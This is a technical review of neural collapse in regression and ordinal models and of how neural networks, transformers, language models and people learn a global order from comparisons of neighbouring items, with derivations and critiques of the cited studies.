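The derivation covers only the last layer, but Rangamani and Unal measured all the layers of eight-layer networks and ResNets. They looked for four signs of collapse in a layer with t targets:

- Nearly all the variance lies in the first t principal components.
- The arrangement of the features matches that of the targets, apart from rotation and scale.
- The weights that read the features respond to those same t dimensions.
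- A linear fit from the features predicts the targets about as well as the whole network does.

In each network, the signs appeared together at some layer and continued to the output. The age network therefore has its line before the last layer, though not in its early layers. Nobody has proved that this must happen. In the corresponding theory for classification, full collapse is not the best solution for deep networks with enough classes, because some lower-rank solutions are better.

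Rangamani and Unal also tested networks that predict several numbers at once, where those numbers vary along fewer dimensions than there are numbers. In one dataset, the targets are four measurements of how long the same matrix multiplication takes on a graphics chip. They are so strongly correlated that they amount to one quantity, and the features contracted onto one dimension instead of four. In a synthetic dataset, ten targets depended on two underlying dimensions, and the features contracted onto two.

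The free-feature model accounts for this. Each principal direction of the targets behaves like a separate one-target problem with its own variance vₖ. The features keep the direction if vₖ is greater than ab, and their variance along it is √(b/a)·(√vₖ − √(ab)). Suppose two uncorrelated targets have variances of 1 and 0.01. With a = b = 0.01, the feature variances are 0.99 and 0.09, so the first-component share is 0.92. With a = b = 0.1, the second feature variance is zero and the features form a perfect line, even though the network has two targets. A line in a network with several targets can mean either that the targets share one underlying quantity or that training has discarded their lower-variance directions.

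### Over-compression

Collapse is not necessary for good predictions. On the driving images with two targets, Rangamani and Unal found collapse with a weight decay of 0.005. Networks trained with a tenth of that or less didn't collapse but had low training and test errors. On synthetic data, a weight decay of 0.001 produced collapsed layers but worse predictions than smaller values did.

Andriopoulos and colleagues studied this drawback by comparing the intrinsic dimension of the features with that of the targets. They call a network over-compressed if its features have a lower intrinsic dimension than the targets. Over-compressed networks had high errors on both training and test data, and the errors grew as the dimension of the features fell.

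Above that threshold, more dimensions continued to help when clean data was plentiful. With few examples or noisy targets, test error was lowest when the two dimensions were about equal, because networks used additional dimensions to fit noise. For a simulated humanoid robot, additional dimensions began to help somewhere between 50,000 and 100,000 examples. In a separate test, a simulated cheetah controlled from camera images performed best when the two dimensions matched, though small differences in prediction error could accompany large differences in performance.

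The abstract's claim that collapse "consistently degrades performance" is too strong, because contraction to the dimension of the targets was sometimes the best outcome. All the datasets in the study also had at least two targets. A line and a single varying target both have intrinsic dimension 1, so a line is not over-compressed for predicting one number.

To explain the prediction errors, Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that a smooth map from a lower-dimensional surface can't cover a higher-dimensional one, so the network can never match some targets exactly. The theorem doesn't give a minimum size for these errors, since a tightly wound curve can pass close to every point in a square. Their other explanation, that a linear last layer cannot straighten a bent surface, seems more relevant to the errors they measured.

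In some networks with two or three targets, Andriopoulos and colleagues found features on a visibly curved one-dimensional path. The free-feature model does not explain these bends. Its best features are a linear transformation of the targets, so discarding one direction of a two-dimensional set of targets leaves a straight line.

Rangamani and Unal are more positive about collapse and suggest that it helps networks generalise, partly because their collapsed networks had similar training and test errors. This is weak evidence, since an over-compressed network can also have similar training and test errors if both are high.

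### Ordered categories

Star ratings and stages of a disease have an order, but no measured distance between one level and the next. Statisticians often handle such labels with a cumulative link model. In a neural network, the model computes a score z = w·h, and thresholds t₀ < t₁ < … < t_Q divide the possible scores into Q intervals, one for each category. The probability of category q is

P(q | z) = g(t_q − z) − g(t_{q−1} − z)

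where g is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Ma, Obuchi and Tanaka (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression*, analyse this model with free features and fixed thresholds. The loss again depends on h only through w·h, so the components of h perpendicular to w vanish. The minimisation problem is the same for every example in a category and has only one solution, so their features coincide. For the logistic function and other common choices of g, these features lie along w in the order of the categories, unless the penalties are strong enough to shrink everything to zero.

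That limit has the same form as in regression. The features vanish when ab reaches the average squared slope of the loss with respect to z, measured at z = 0. For squared error the slope there is −y, and its average square is v. (For ordered categories, the proof assumes that the length of w changes continuously and in one direction as the penalties change.)

When the penalties are very weak and g is symmetric, each category's score approaches the midpoint of its interval:

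z_q = (t_{q−1} + t_q)/2

This is because P(q | z) is the area between two thresholds under a symmetric hump centred on z, which is largest when z is midway between them. In one of the paper's examples, with thresholds of −10, −8, 3 and 10, the three categories end up at −9, −2.5 and 6.5. The gaps of 6.5 and 9 depend only on the thresholds, so distances along such a line don't show how different the categories are. In regression, by contrast, distances are proportional to differences between targets. If the outermost thresholds are infinite, as in the standard model, the two end categories have no midpoint, and their scores move outwards as the penalties weaken.

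Ma and colleagues tested the theory on five tabular datasets and on UTKFace, with ages grouped into five-year bands. The features approached a line whether the thresholds were fixed or learned, although the theory covers only fixed ones. The midpoint rule held only for fixed thresholds. On the face images, networks with learned thresholds also made worse predictions and failed to recognise at least one age band throughout training.

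The same age bands would produce a different shape if the network treated them as unordered categories. In ordinary classification with equally common classes, the class averages move to the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle, so every pair is equally far apart. Five classes then spread equally across four dimensions, so the first-component share is only 0.25. Whether the features form a line therefore depends on the choice of loss. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) uses this as a design principle by training an image encoder to arrange its features for navigation actions in order along one dimension, without relying on the theory behind the collapse.

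### What the model leaves out

*The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* provides the most direct test of the free-feature model. It replaced weight decay with penalties on the features and last-layer weights, and removed the final ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Under these conditions, the trained networks behaved as the model predicts.

Ordinary networks often keep the ReLU, which prevents features from having negative coordinates. The formula h = y·w/(|w|² + a) requires negative coordinates, because it places the features of above-average and below-average targets on opposite sides of the origin. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024), a study of classification, starts from a version of the model that allows only non-negative features.

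The same restriction changes the prediction for regression. Features for above-average targets would be nonzero only in coordinates with positive weights, and features for below-average targets only in those with negative weights. If the targets are spread evenly around their average and the penalties are weak, the optimal features lie on two perpendicular rays. The first component then accounts for 80% of the variance, and the order is preserved. But the features of the speed and age networks were still concentrated on one component, even though both networks had a final ReLU. The simpler model predicts this result better than the more realistic one, so a penalty on features is probably an imperfect substitute for weight decay in all the layers.

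More importantly, the model omits the inputs, so it can place two nearly identical photographs at opposite ends of the line. This is much harder for a network that computes both features with the same weights. Mixon, Parshall and Pi acknowledge that their model has "no hope of generalizing to a test set", because it defines features only for the training examples.

If someone shuffled the ages among the photographs, the model would predict the same line, with the same share and perfect order. A real network large enough to memorise the shuffled ages could also form such a line without learning anything about how faces age. The difference would show up on new photographs, because their positions on the line would have no relation to the people's true ages.

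## Learning a full order from comparisons of neighbours

A regression network trains on examples labelled with the correct number. A network can also learn a scale from pairs of items labelled only with which one ranks higher. In the sparsest version of this task, the network trains only on pairs that are neighbours in the order. N items have N − 1 such pairs, and the network has to infer the order of the other (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 pairs.

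### Transitive inference in people and animals

Psychologists call this ability transitive inference. Jean Piaget thought that children under about seven could not conclude that Alice is taller than Carol from "Alice is taller than Betty" and "Betty is taller than Carol". In 1971 Bryant and Trabasso suspected that younger children simply forgot the statements, so they trained children thoroughly with rods of different lengths. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* explains that they also needed more than three rods. With three, A is always the longer one and C never is, so a child can choose between them without using B. With five rods and four trained pairs, B and D make a fair test, because each was the longer rod in one training pair and the shorter in another.

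Many animals, including monkeys, rats, fish and wasps, pass similar tests (Cheng and Lippl, 2026, *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*).

Two effects appear in most of these experiments. In the symbolic distance effect, people and animals compare items more accurately, and often faster, when the items are further apart in the order. In the terminal item effect, they do better when one of the two items is at either end of the order.

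Positions on an internal line explain the distance effect more easily than step-by-step reasoning does. A learner that reasoned from A to B, then from B to C, would show the opposite effect, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes a comparison as the subtraction of two noisy positions. If neighbours are one unit apart and the noise in each position has a standard deviation of 1, the comparison is correct 76 per cent of the time for neighbours, 92 per cent for items two places apart and 98 per cent for items three places apart.

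In *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations*, Ciranka, Linde-Domingo and colleagues (2022) tested people on eight pictures with a hidden order. In the three experiments that gave feedback only on neighbours, 128 participants answered about 70 per cent of the other pairs correctly and did better when the pictures were further apart in the order. Models that assigned each picture a single value explained these answers better than models in which participants also chained remembered pairs together. Participants did unusually well on neighbouring pairs, which suggests that they also remembered some of those pairs individually.

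The distance effect depends on how people learned the order. In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained forty people on one order of seven items, and accuracy on those items rose with distance. When the same people had to order new items from statements in front of them, their accuracy fell with distance, as expected if they were reasoning step by step. An internal line is therefore a plausible explanation for orders learned gradually, but not for every transitive inference.

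Group averages can also hide differences between people. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* finds both effects in its group results, although individual participants had settled on stable rankings that differed from one another and from the true order.

### Why one score per item is enough

Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed that many simple learners make transitive inferences without anything resembling a rule of logic. The simplest case is an additive output, to which each item contributes separately. Let the output f(j, k) be positive when the network ranks item j above item k. An additive output has the form

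f(j, k) = u_j + v_k

where u_j depends only on the item in first place and v_k only on the item in second place. Swapping the items should reverse the answer, so f(j, k) = −f(k, j). It follows that (u_j + v_j) + (u_k + v_k) = 0 for every pair. With three or more items, this is possible only if u_j + v_j = 0 for each item. Writing r_j for u_j gives

f(j, k) = r_j − r_k

The network must therefore give each item a single score and compare the scores. Its answers are always transitive, because r_A > r_B and r_B > r_C imply r_A > r_C. If training brings the output to 1 for every neighbouring pair, neighbouring scores are 1 apart, so the output for items m places apart is m. The network then orders every pair correctly and shows a distance effect without training on distant pairs.

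Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, use ordinary least squares to find a linear classifier for a task that researchers often give to people and animals. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) uses additive scores to explain why transformers pretrained on linear regression can make transitive inferences.

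The scores describe only the network's output, so the vectors that produce them need not lie on a line.

### When pairs have their own codes

Hidden units usually mix the two items, and some respond mainly to a particular combination. A network could then memorise "A beats B" as an isolated fact. Lippl and colleagues measure this tendency with a single number, the conjunctivity factor α. To calculate it, one takes the inner product of the hidden activity for two pairs as a measure of their similarity. Let κ_s be the similarity of a pair to itself, κ_o the similarity of two pairs that share one item in the same place, and κ_d the similarity of two pairs that don't. Then

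α = 1 − 2(κ_o − κ_d)/(κ_s − κ_d)

Suppose each item has one unit for first place and another for second place. The three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, so α is 0 and the output is additive. If each pair has its own unit, the similarities are 1, 0 and 0, so α is 1. This network works as a lookup table and cannot infer anything about new pairs. Cheng and Lippl give an α of about 0.15 for a network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. The formula assumes that every two items are equally alike, which is reasonable for arbitrary pictures but less so for words.

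For fixed hidden features, Cheng and Lippl write the output as scores plus a memory term:

f(j, k) = r_j − r_k + t_jk

The term t_jk is zero for every pair that was not in training, so the scores alone determine how the network generalises. Among the solutions that fit the training pairs, training with a very weak weight penalty selects the one that minimises

(2/(1 − α))·Σr_j² + (1/α)·Σt_jk²

where the second sum counts each trained pair once. This minimum never relies on memory alone if α is below 1. Starting from pure memorisation, with every score at 0 and every t at 1, one can raise the top item's score by a small amount ε and reduce the memory term for its pair by the same amount. The cost of the score grows with ε², but the saving on memory is roughly proportional to ε, so a small enough step always lowers the total.

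The best scores have an exact formula. If the items run from 1 at the top to N at the bottom,

r_j = sinh(((N + 1)/2 − j)λ) / [sinh((N + 1)λ/2) − sinh((N − 1)λ/2)], with cosh λ = 1/(1 − α)

For five items and α = 0.15, the scores are 1.08, 0.46, 0, −0.46 and −1.08. The memory terms raise the output for every trained pair to exactly 1. Among the untrained pairs, the output is 0.92 for B and D, 1.08 for A and C, 1.54 for A and D, and 2.16 for A and E. The output is larger when the items are further apart and, at the same distance, when the pair includes an end item. If the inputs are noisy, larger outputs mean fewer errors, which produces both behavioural effects. The trained pair B–C also has a larger output than the untrained pair B–D, although its items are closer together. This fits the results of Ciranka and colleagues, whose participants did well on neighbouring pairs. The formula does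 not explain why those participants distinguished low-ranking pictures better than high-ranking ones. Ciranka and colleagues attribute this to people revising mainly their opinion of the winner in each pair.

Cheng and Lippl also tested the theory on small pretrained language models, finetuned on neighbouring pairs from invented orders of nine sports teams. A model can answer any question about the top team by learning only that it always wins, so they analysed pairs without end items separately. The models generally did better than chance on these pairs too. Accuracy was higher for teams further apart in the order and for pairs nearer its ends, whether finetuning adjusted all the weights or only the last layer. Full finetuning produced a different pattern for poker hands, which the models already knew something about.

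The theory depends on the hidden features staying fixed. When Lippl and colleagues let networks learn their features (the rich regime), the networks generalised poorly on transitive inference. These networks also minimised a norm, but it was the norm of the hidden weights, which produced a local code without transitivity. Whether a preference for small weights favours a global order therefore depends on which weights the penalty covers and what other solutions those weights allow.

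### Singh's transformers

Singh trained transformers that could learn their features, including a vector for every item. Each had one layer with two attention heads and a feed-forward part. The input was an item, a question mark and a second item, and the network had to output "before" or "after". The items had no features of their own, and their order was arbitrary.

Singh used orders of 10, 15 and 20 items. The vectors had 32 dimensions for 10 and 15 items and 64 for 20, because networks with larger vectors learned the longest order more reliably. Singh reports about 50,000 parameters, which fits the 64-dimensional network. The 32-dimensional one has about 13,000. For 15 items, Singh trained the network on the 14 neighbouring pairs in both directions (28 inputs) and tested it on the other 182 ordered pairs. Training ran for up to 50,000 steps with the AdamW optimiser, and Singh tried several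 strengths of weight decay for each length.

The networks learned the 28 training inputs almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose much later, together with the first-component share of the item vectors. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. Before training, the items' positions on the first principal component had essentially no relation to rank. At the best point for 15 items, they increased steadily with rank, with a rank alignment of 0.96. Runs without weight decay never became organised. In the other runs, both accuracy and the first-component share fell again after the peak, although the training settings stayed the same.

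Singh also looked for a distance effect. Because accuracy had reached its ceiling, Singh measured confidence instead, as the difference between the network's raw scores for the correct and incorrect answers. Both confidence and the items' separation on the first component increased with the difference in the items' ranks. The separation result adds little, because points that lie nearly in order along a line are bound to be further apart when their ranks are further apart. Confidence is better evidence because it comes from the network's output.

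Singh took all these results from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the distant pairs. Using the same pairs to choose and evaluate the network makes the reported accuracy optimistic. The choice also favours an ordered line, because a network that compares scores and gets nearly every pair right must have scores that are nearly in order. Chance is still not a plausible explanation for the rank alignment, since a random order of 15 items reaches 0.96 far less often than once in a million. But the results don't show how long the order lasts or how often it appears, and Singh gives no figures for variation between random seeds. Results from several seeds, with a stopping point fixed in advance, would answer both questions.

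There is less evidence for concentration than for order. Singh plots the first-component share during training but gives no values for it in the main text or in the appendix, which has the same plots for 10 and 20 items. The rank alignment cannot replace these values, because a 15-step random walk in a high-dimensional space would have an even higher rank alignment.

### The minimum-norm line

To explain the line, Singh considers a simplified problem in which a fixed direction w of length 1 reads a score s_i from each item's vector. Training requires each score to exceed the one below it by at least a margin γ, and weight decay selects the vectors with the smallest total squared length. As in regression, any part of a vector at right angles to w adds length without helping the fit, so it vanishes. What remains is a problem about the scores alone:

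minimise Σs_i², subject to s_{i+1} − s_i ≥ γ for i = 1, …, N − 1

Here item 1 is the lowest and item N the highest. Singh proves that all gaps in the solution equal γ. A shorter proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which measure how strongly each constraint pushes on the solution. Let μ_k ≥ 0 be the multiplier for the gap between items k and k + 1, and set μ_0 = μ_N = 0 because there are no gaps beyond the ends. Setting the derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives

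2s_i = μ_{i−1} − μ_i

Adding these equations for all the items above gap k cancels every multiplier except one:

μ_k = 2(s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + … + s_N)

The multiplier on each gap is thus twice the sum of the scores above it. Adding the equations for all N items shows that the scores sum to zero. Since the scores increase with rank, those above any gap have a higher average than the whole set, so their sum is positive and every multiplier is positive. A constraint with a positive multiplier must hold exactly, so every gap equals γ. The scores are evenly spaced around zero:

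s_i = γ(i − (N + 1)/2)

The solution is unique because the sum of squares is strictly convex. For five items and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the multipliers are 4, 6, 6 and 4.

This result makes a line plausible as the preferred solution of the simplified problem, but the real network departs from that problem's assumptions in at least two ways. It can store pairs as units in its feed-forward part, whereas the theorem allows only comparisons of scores. It also normalises the vectors before its attention and feed-forward parts process them, which removes differences in length. Two items at positions 1 and 2 on a line through the origin would become identical after this step if the network did not first add a vector for their place in the input. A single weighted sum is therefore only a rough description of how the network processes its items.

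The decline after the peak is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. Singh attributes it to the training trajectory, which the theorem does not cover. But if weight decay "must" prefer the line, as Singh writes, longer training under the same penalty should preserve it. Perhaps the line is not the solution with the lowest penalty when all the network's weights can change. The poor generalisation that Lippl and colleagues found in feature-learning networks would fit this explanation, but an unstable optimiser could also have caused the decline, and Singh's measurements cannot distinguish the two.

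### What stretches the ends

In Singh's plot for 15 items, the middle items are close together and the two end items lie further out than they would if the spacing were even. Singh argues that the minimum-norm solution predicts this pattern. Each end item appears in only one constraint and each middle item in two, so moving the end items outwards supposedly increases the norm less.

The proof above already includes this difference, and the gaps are still equal. Each constraint sets only a minimum gap, so nothing in the problem favours moving the end items further out. A small outward step also increases the sum of squares more for an end item than for an inner item, because the increase is proportional to the item's distance from zero. For five items with a margin of 1, the evenly spaced scores have a sum of squares of 10. Moving the two end items to −2.15 and 2.15 raises it to 11.2 without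 satisfying any additional constraint.

Singh's networks did not train with a fixed margin, however. They used cross-entropy, which for two possible answers is the logistic loss. It falls as a gap g grows but never reaches zero, so each gap depends on a balance between the loss and the penalty. With the same scores and a penalty of strength c, the problem becomes

minimise Σ log(1 + e^(−g_k)) + (c/2)·Σs_i², where g_k = s_{k+1} − s_k

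Adding up the derivatives for all the items above gap k now gives

1/(1 + e^(g_k)) = c·(s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + … + s_N)

The left side is the outward force of the loss on the gap, which is stronger for smaller gaps. The right side is the total inward pull of the penalty on the items above the gap. This pull is largest in the middle of the order, so the middle gaps are the smallest. For five items and c = 0.1, the scores are approximately −2.15, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.15.

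A row of balls behaves similarly when a force pulls every ball towards the middle. A fixed margin acts like rigid rods between the balls, where the middle rods carry the greatest load but keep their length. The logistic loss acts like springs between them, and the middle springs shorten most. Squared error with a memory term also acts like springs, because memory can make up for part of a small gap.

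| Objective for five items | Scores | End gap divided by inner gap |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of at least 1, smallest sum of squares | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| Logistic loss with penalty (0.1/2)·Σs² | −2.15, −0.85, 0, 0.85, 2.15 | 1.53 |
| Squared error with α = 0.15 and a negligible penalty | −1.08, −0.46, 0, 0.46, 1.08 | 1.35 |

The stretch grows with the number of items. As the penalty in the logistic problem approaches zero, the difference between the end gap and the middle gap approaches log 1.5 (0.41) for five items and log 4 (1.39) for fifteen. The gaps themselves keep growing, so their ratio approaches 1 and the spacing becomes even in the limit. Singh's theorem describes this limit, so the logistic loss is consistent with it.

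Incomplete training could stretch the ends too. When all the scores are still equal, each comparison pushes its higher item up and its lower item down by the same amount. A middle item is the higher one in one pair and the lower one in another, so its two pushes cancel and only the end items move at first. Ciranka and colleagues found that a simple model of value learning learned about the end items but never separated the middle ones. The model learned the full order once the size of each update depended on the current difference between the two items. Singh's checkpoint comes from a network that was still changing, so this early phase could partly explain its stretched ends.

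Better performance at the ends of the order is therefore consistent with items being represented on a line, in Singh's networks as in people, but it does not show how the learner formed that representation.

### Learning the order without moving the items

Yang and Maass (2026), in *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations*, studied an even simpler learner. A single linear neuron receives an item's code a_i and outputs the score r(a_i) = w·a_i. The codes are fixed and orthogonal or nearly so, and only the weights w change. Yang and Maass call their method the Rank Learning Rule. When the neuron learns that item i ranks below item j, it checks whether the score of j exceeds that of i by at least a margin δ. If so, it does nothing. If not, it updates its weights:

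w ← w + η(a_j − a_i)

The learning rate η is 0.1 and the margin δ is 1. The update follows from gradient descent on the hinge loss, max(0, δ − (r(a_j) − r(a_i))), which is zero when r(a_j) exceeds r(a_i) by at least δ. The rule has no weight decay.

With five items whose codes have length 1 and all weights starting at zero, one round of updates on the four neighbouring pairs moves the lowest item to −0.1 and the highest to 0.1. The other three return to 0, because each moves up once and down once. After ten rounds the end items are at −1 and 1, and the others are still at 0. The gap between the two lowest items is now wide enough that the pair produces no update, so in the next round the second-lowest item moves down but not back up. The order spreads inwards from the ends as pairs reach a wide enough gap and stop producing updates.

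Yang and Maass prove that the rule makes only finitely many updates for any finite set of nonzero orthogonal codes, any positive learning rate and any sequence of comparisons consistent with one order. The proof is by contradiction and considers the items that would take part in infinitely many updates. After some point, the lowest of these items appears only in updates that push it down, so its score falls without limit. The next item up can move upwards only when its score is less than δ above that of a lower item, and those scores are all falling without limit, so its score does too. Repeating the argument sends every score in the group to minus infinity. But after some point the highest item appears only in updates that push it up, so its score must go to plus infinity, which is a contradiction.

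The theorem guarantees that the process ends, but not how soon. In simulations with ten items, a neuron trained only on neighbouring pairs needed 93.6 updates on average to order all the items correctly. It still learned quickly when the codes overlapped somewhat, with an average cosine of 0.1. The rule also allows comparisons of items that are not neighbours, because it requires a minimum gap rather than an exact one.

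When the order first became correct, the scores that Yang and Maass measured formed an S-shaped curve, with wider gaps at the ends. They attribute this shape to the end items being pushed in only one direction, and use it to explain the terminal item effect. Weight decay cannot be the cause, because training used none. The convergence theorem doesn't determine the spacing. The rule never narrows a gap for being too wide, so the final scores can depend on the learning rate and the sequence of examples.

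A small extension lets the neuron join two separately learned orders. Each item also activates a code shared by all items in its order, and the weights on this shared code learn eight times faster than the others. When the neuron learns that the first item of one order comes after the last item of the other, the update mostly shifts each order as a whole. Two presentations of that pair were enough to place every item correctly in the combined order. If each item had only its own separate weights, the neuron would have to move the items one by one.

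### Order and collapse have different causes

Yang and Maass's neuron learns a perfect order without changing the codes of its items. With ten orthogonal codes of equal length, the first-component share stays at 11 per cent, the value for unrelated vectors. The order exists only in the weights that read the codes, so applying PCA to the codes would not reveal it, even though the neuron uses it for every comparison.

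Learning an order from neighbours requires a score for each item and updates that depend on how well the current scores separate a pair. The vectors themselves collapse onto a line only if training can also change them and something such as weight decay removes their differences in other directions. Suppose ten items have scores spaced one unit apart, but each vector also has a component of length 3 in its own direction, perpendicular to w and to the other items' directions. The first-component share is then only about 0.56, even though every comparison is correct.

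The Rank Learning Rule's single neuron can only compare scores, whereas a transformer can also memorise pairs. This difference may explain why the rule succeeds even though Singh found that networks without weight decay never organise. Weight decay may therefore affect Singh's networks in two ways, by discouraging them from memorising pairs and by shrinking the parts of the vectors that don't affect the scores. The theorem covers only the second effect, because its simplified network can't memorise pairs.

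Accuracy and the first-component share rise together in the experiments, so the results don't show whether generalisation depends on the collapse. One test would be to freeze the item vectors at random orthogonal values and train the rest of the transformer with the same weight decay. If the transformer still ordered the distant pairs correctly, the collapse would be a by-product of weight decay, not a requirement for transitive inference.

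## Ordering tasks that networks solve without a line

A network trained on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order can solve the task by giving each item a score, and weight decay can then draw the items onto a line. This happens only if scores are the easiest way to get the training answers right. If the network can find the answers in its input, work them out step by step or memorise them, it may never learn a global order.

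### Copying the answer from the input

Transformers can learn through in-weights learning, which changes their parameters during training, or through in-context learning, which uses information in the current input without changing the parameters. What a transformer learns in its weights is available for every later input. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* compares the two kinds of learning on the same task, using a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward part.

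The items, A to G, were seven pictures of handwritten characters, which a separate image network had converted into fixed vectors. The input was a series of picture pairs. Every pair except the last was followed by a label of +1 if the first picture ranked higher and −1 if the second did. The network had to supply the label for the last pair, which during training was always two neighbours in the ranking.

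In the in-weights version, the order never changed, and the earlier pairs were irrelevant pictures with random labels. In the in-context version, every input had a new random order. The earlier pairs were all the neighbouring pairs in both directions, with correct labels, so the input already contained the answer to every training question.

The in-weights network generalised to pairs it had never seen and did better when the items were further apart. The in-context network answered questions about neighbours but performed at chance on pairs such as B and D. It did better when the pair contained A or G, but pairs with an end item don't require transitive inference. Adding feed-forward layers made no difference.

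The researchers then applied PCA to the final-layer activity for all 42 possible questions. Each point represents a pair of items, so an ordered component would arrange the points by their signed difference in rank, from −6 (G against A) to +6 (A against G). In the in-weights network, the first component had this order and explained about 41 per cent of the variance. In the in-context network, the first component explained about 73 per cent, but it only separated the trained pairs by their answers. Neither of the first two components distinguished D–F from F–D.

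Two tight clusters, one for each answer, also lie on a line, so a larger first-component share is not evidence of more order. Even a correlation with signed distance could mislead. For example, a component could place every neighbouring pair, and every pair with an end item, at +1 or −1 according to the correct answer, and all other pairs at 0. Its correlation with signed distance would be 0.74, although it would contain no information about the six pairs that test transitive inference fairly (B–D, B–E, B–F, C–E, C–F and D–F).

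The in-context network found its answers with a match-and-copy mechanism, usually called an induction circuit:

1. In the first layer, attention heads at each label copy information from the pair just before it. The label's vector then holds both the pair and its answer.
2. In the second layer, heads at the question attend to the label whose pair matches the question, and copy its answer.

B and D have no matching pair, so there is nothing to copy. The second-layer heads began to attend to the matching label just as the training loss dropped sharply. Switching off these heads one at a time had little effect, except for one head that attended only weakly to the matching label. When the researchers left on just that head and one other, accuracy depended on how strongly the other head attended to the matching label. This supports the proposed mechanism, although it is less clear what the weakly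 attending head does.

The same architecture can learn transitive inference in context. It did so when training included questions about distant pairs, but it showed no distance effect. When it was instead pretrained on a different task, in which each input contained twelve examples of a new linear function, y = Wx plus noise, the network ordered distant pairs correctly without further training and showed a distance effect. Its first component accounted for about 72 per cent of the variance and followed signed distance, and the network had no match-and-copy heads.

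Linear regression helps because the network receives each pair as the two items' vectors concatenated, so any linear function of that input is a sum of one term for each item. A network that fits such a function to the labelled pairs will therefore infer an order, whereas one that matches pairs will not.

The first principal component explained almost the same share of variance in the two in-context networks (73 and 72 per cent), but only one network had learned an order. The PCA results come from single training runs, whereas the difference in behaviour held across ten random seeds.

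The paper also tested large language models, telling them to imagine the items on a number line or a circle. All but the smallest model did better with the number line. This is weak evidence about their representations, because the experiment measured only answers, and an instruction to imagine a circle could be confusing.

### Stored ranks and step-by-step reasoning

Russin and colleagues describe two strategies for ordering items. The geometric strategy uses ranks learned in advance and answers any question about two items with a single comparison. The algebraic strategy stores no ranks. It starts at one of the two items and moves in one direction, from neighbour to neighbour, through the relations in the input. If it reaches the other item, the direction of travel gives their order. If it reaches an end of the order first, the other item must lie in the opposite direction.

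The two strategies predict opposite distance effects. For the geometric strategy, Russin and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the difference in rank, so the probability of a correct answer at distance d is Φ(d/3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the algebraic strategy, they allow a random number of steps from one to five, followed by a guess if the search is unfinished. With nine items, and no questions about the two end items, these assumptions give the following accuracies:

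| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Algebraic | 100% | 85% | 82.5% | 80% | 77.5% | 75% |

The forty people in the first experiment showed both effects in their accuracy, and their response times fit this explanation. Responses to new items became much slower as distance grew, whereas responses for the trained order were faster and did not depend significantly on distance.

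Small transformers behaved similarly. Russin and colleagues first trained them to write out reasoning steps for many orders, then finetuned them on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order. Accuracy rose with distance for the fixed order and fell with distance for new orders given in the input. These networks were trained without weight decay, although Singh's networks never became organised without it. Perhaps the pretraining on other orders made up for this.

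For large language models, the familiar orders were based on facts such as the populations of countries, and the new ones were invented rankings of people by height. When the models answered directly, 15 of 18 showed the same reversal. When they reasoned in writing, 18 of 19 wrote more text for more distant pairs in the invented rankings. However, earlier studies cited by Russin and colleagues found an ordinary distance effect in language models even for orders given in the prompt, so the reversal may depend on the details of the task.

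A second experiment with people shows that strategy depends on more than whether the relations are on the screen. Participants read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and answered questions according to them. When the statements were true, accuracy rose with distance, as if people were relying on what they already knew. When the statements followed a shuffled order, accuracy fell with distance. The researchers excluded 17 people from the shuffled group for answering at chance, but only one from the other group. The differences between the groups remained significant with these people included.

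Distance effects are only indirect evidence of a mechanism, so Russin and colleagues also intervened inside the networks. To disrupt the geometric strategy, they found the direction in each layer that best encoded rank in the familiar order and removed the differences between items along it. To disrupt the algebraic strategy, they took the attention heads that read the relevant relations during reasoning and replaced their output with its average.

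In the small transformers, erasing the rank direction substantially reduced the accuracy of direct answers about the familiar order but left answers after reasoning largely intact. The erasure also removed the familiar order's influence when the input contradicted that order. Disabling two attention heads made answers after reasoning much worse but did not change direct answers about the familiar order. The language model Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern for the populations of US states, with 32 of its 4,096 heads disabled.

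This is good evidence that the networks use a stored order, but it does not show that their items lie on a line, since rank can also be read along a single direction when items are spread over many dimensions. The small transformers in this test had also trained on pairs at every distance from one to six, so the test does not show that training on neighbours alone produces stored ranks.

The strategies can also interfere with each other during learning. In another experiment, the small transformers reasoned through each example while learning a fixed order. Disabling the two context-reading heads during this training improved the transformers' later performance on untrained pairs from that order. With the heads on, reasoning produced many correct answers, which probably left less error to drive changes in the weights. Russin and colleagues compare this with an earlier drug study that had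 only 11 people per drug. In that study, people who learned an order after taking midazolam, which impairs explicit memory, later did better on new pairs.

The strategy a network learns depends on how often the same order recurs. Storing an order takes effort during training but makes each later answer easier, so it is worthwhile only for an order that comes up repeatedly. Russin and colleagues trained networks on 100 orders of the same items, with the m-th order appearing in proportion to m⁻ˢ. When all orders were equally common (s = 0), the networks were better at reading new orders from the input than at recalling stored ones. When s was 10, and nearly all the examples came from one order, they were better at recalling stored orders. Networks did well at both when s was between 2 and 4, where the most common order made up roughly 61 to 92 per cent of the training examples.

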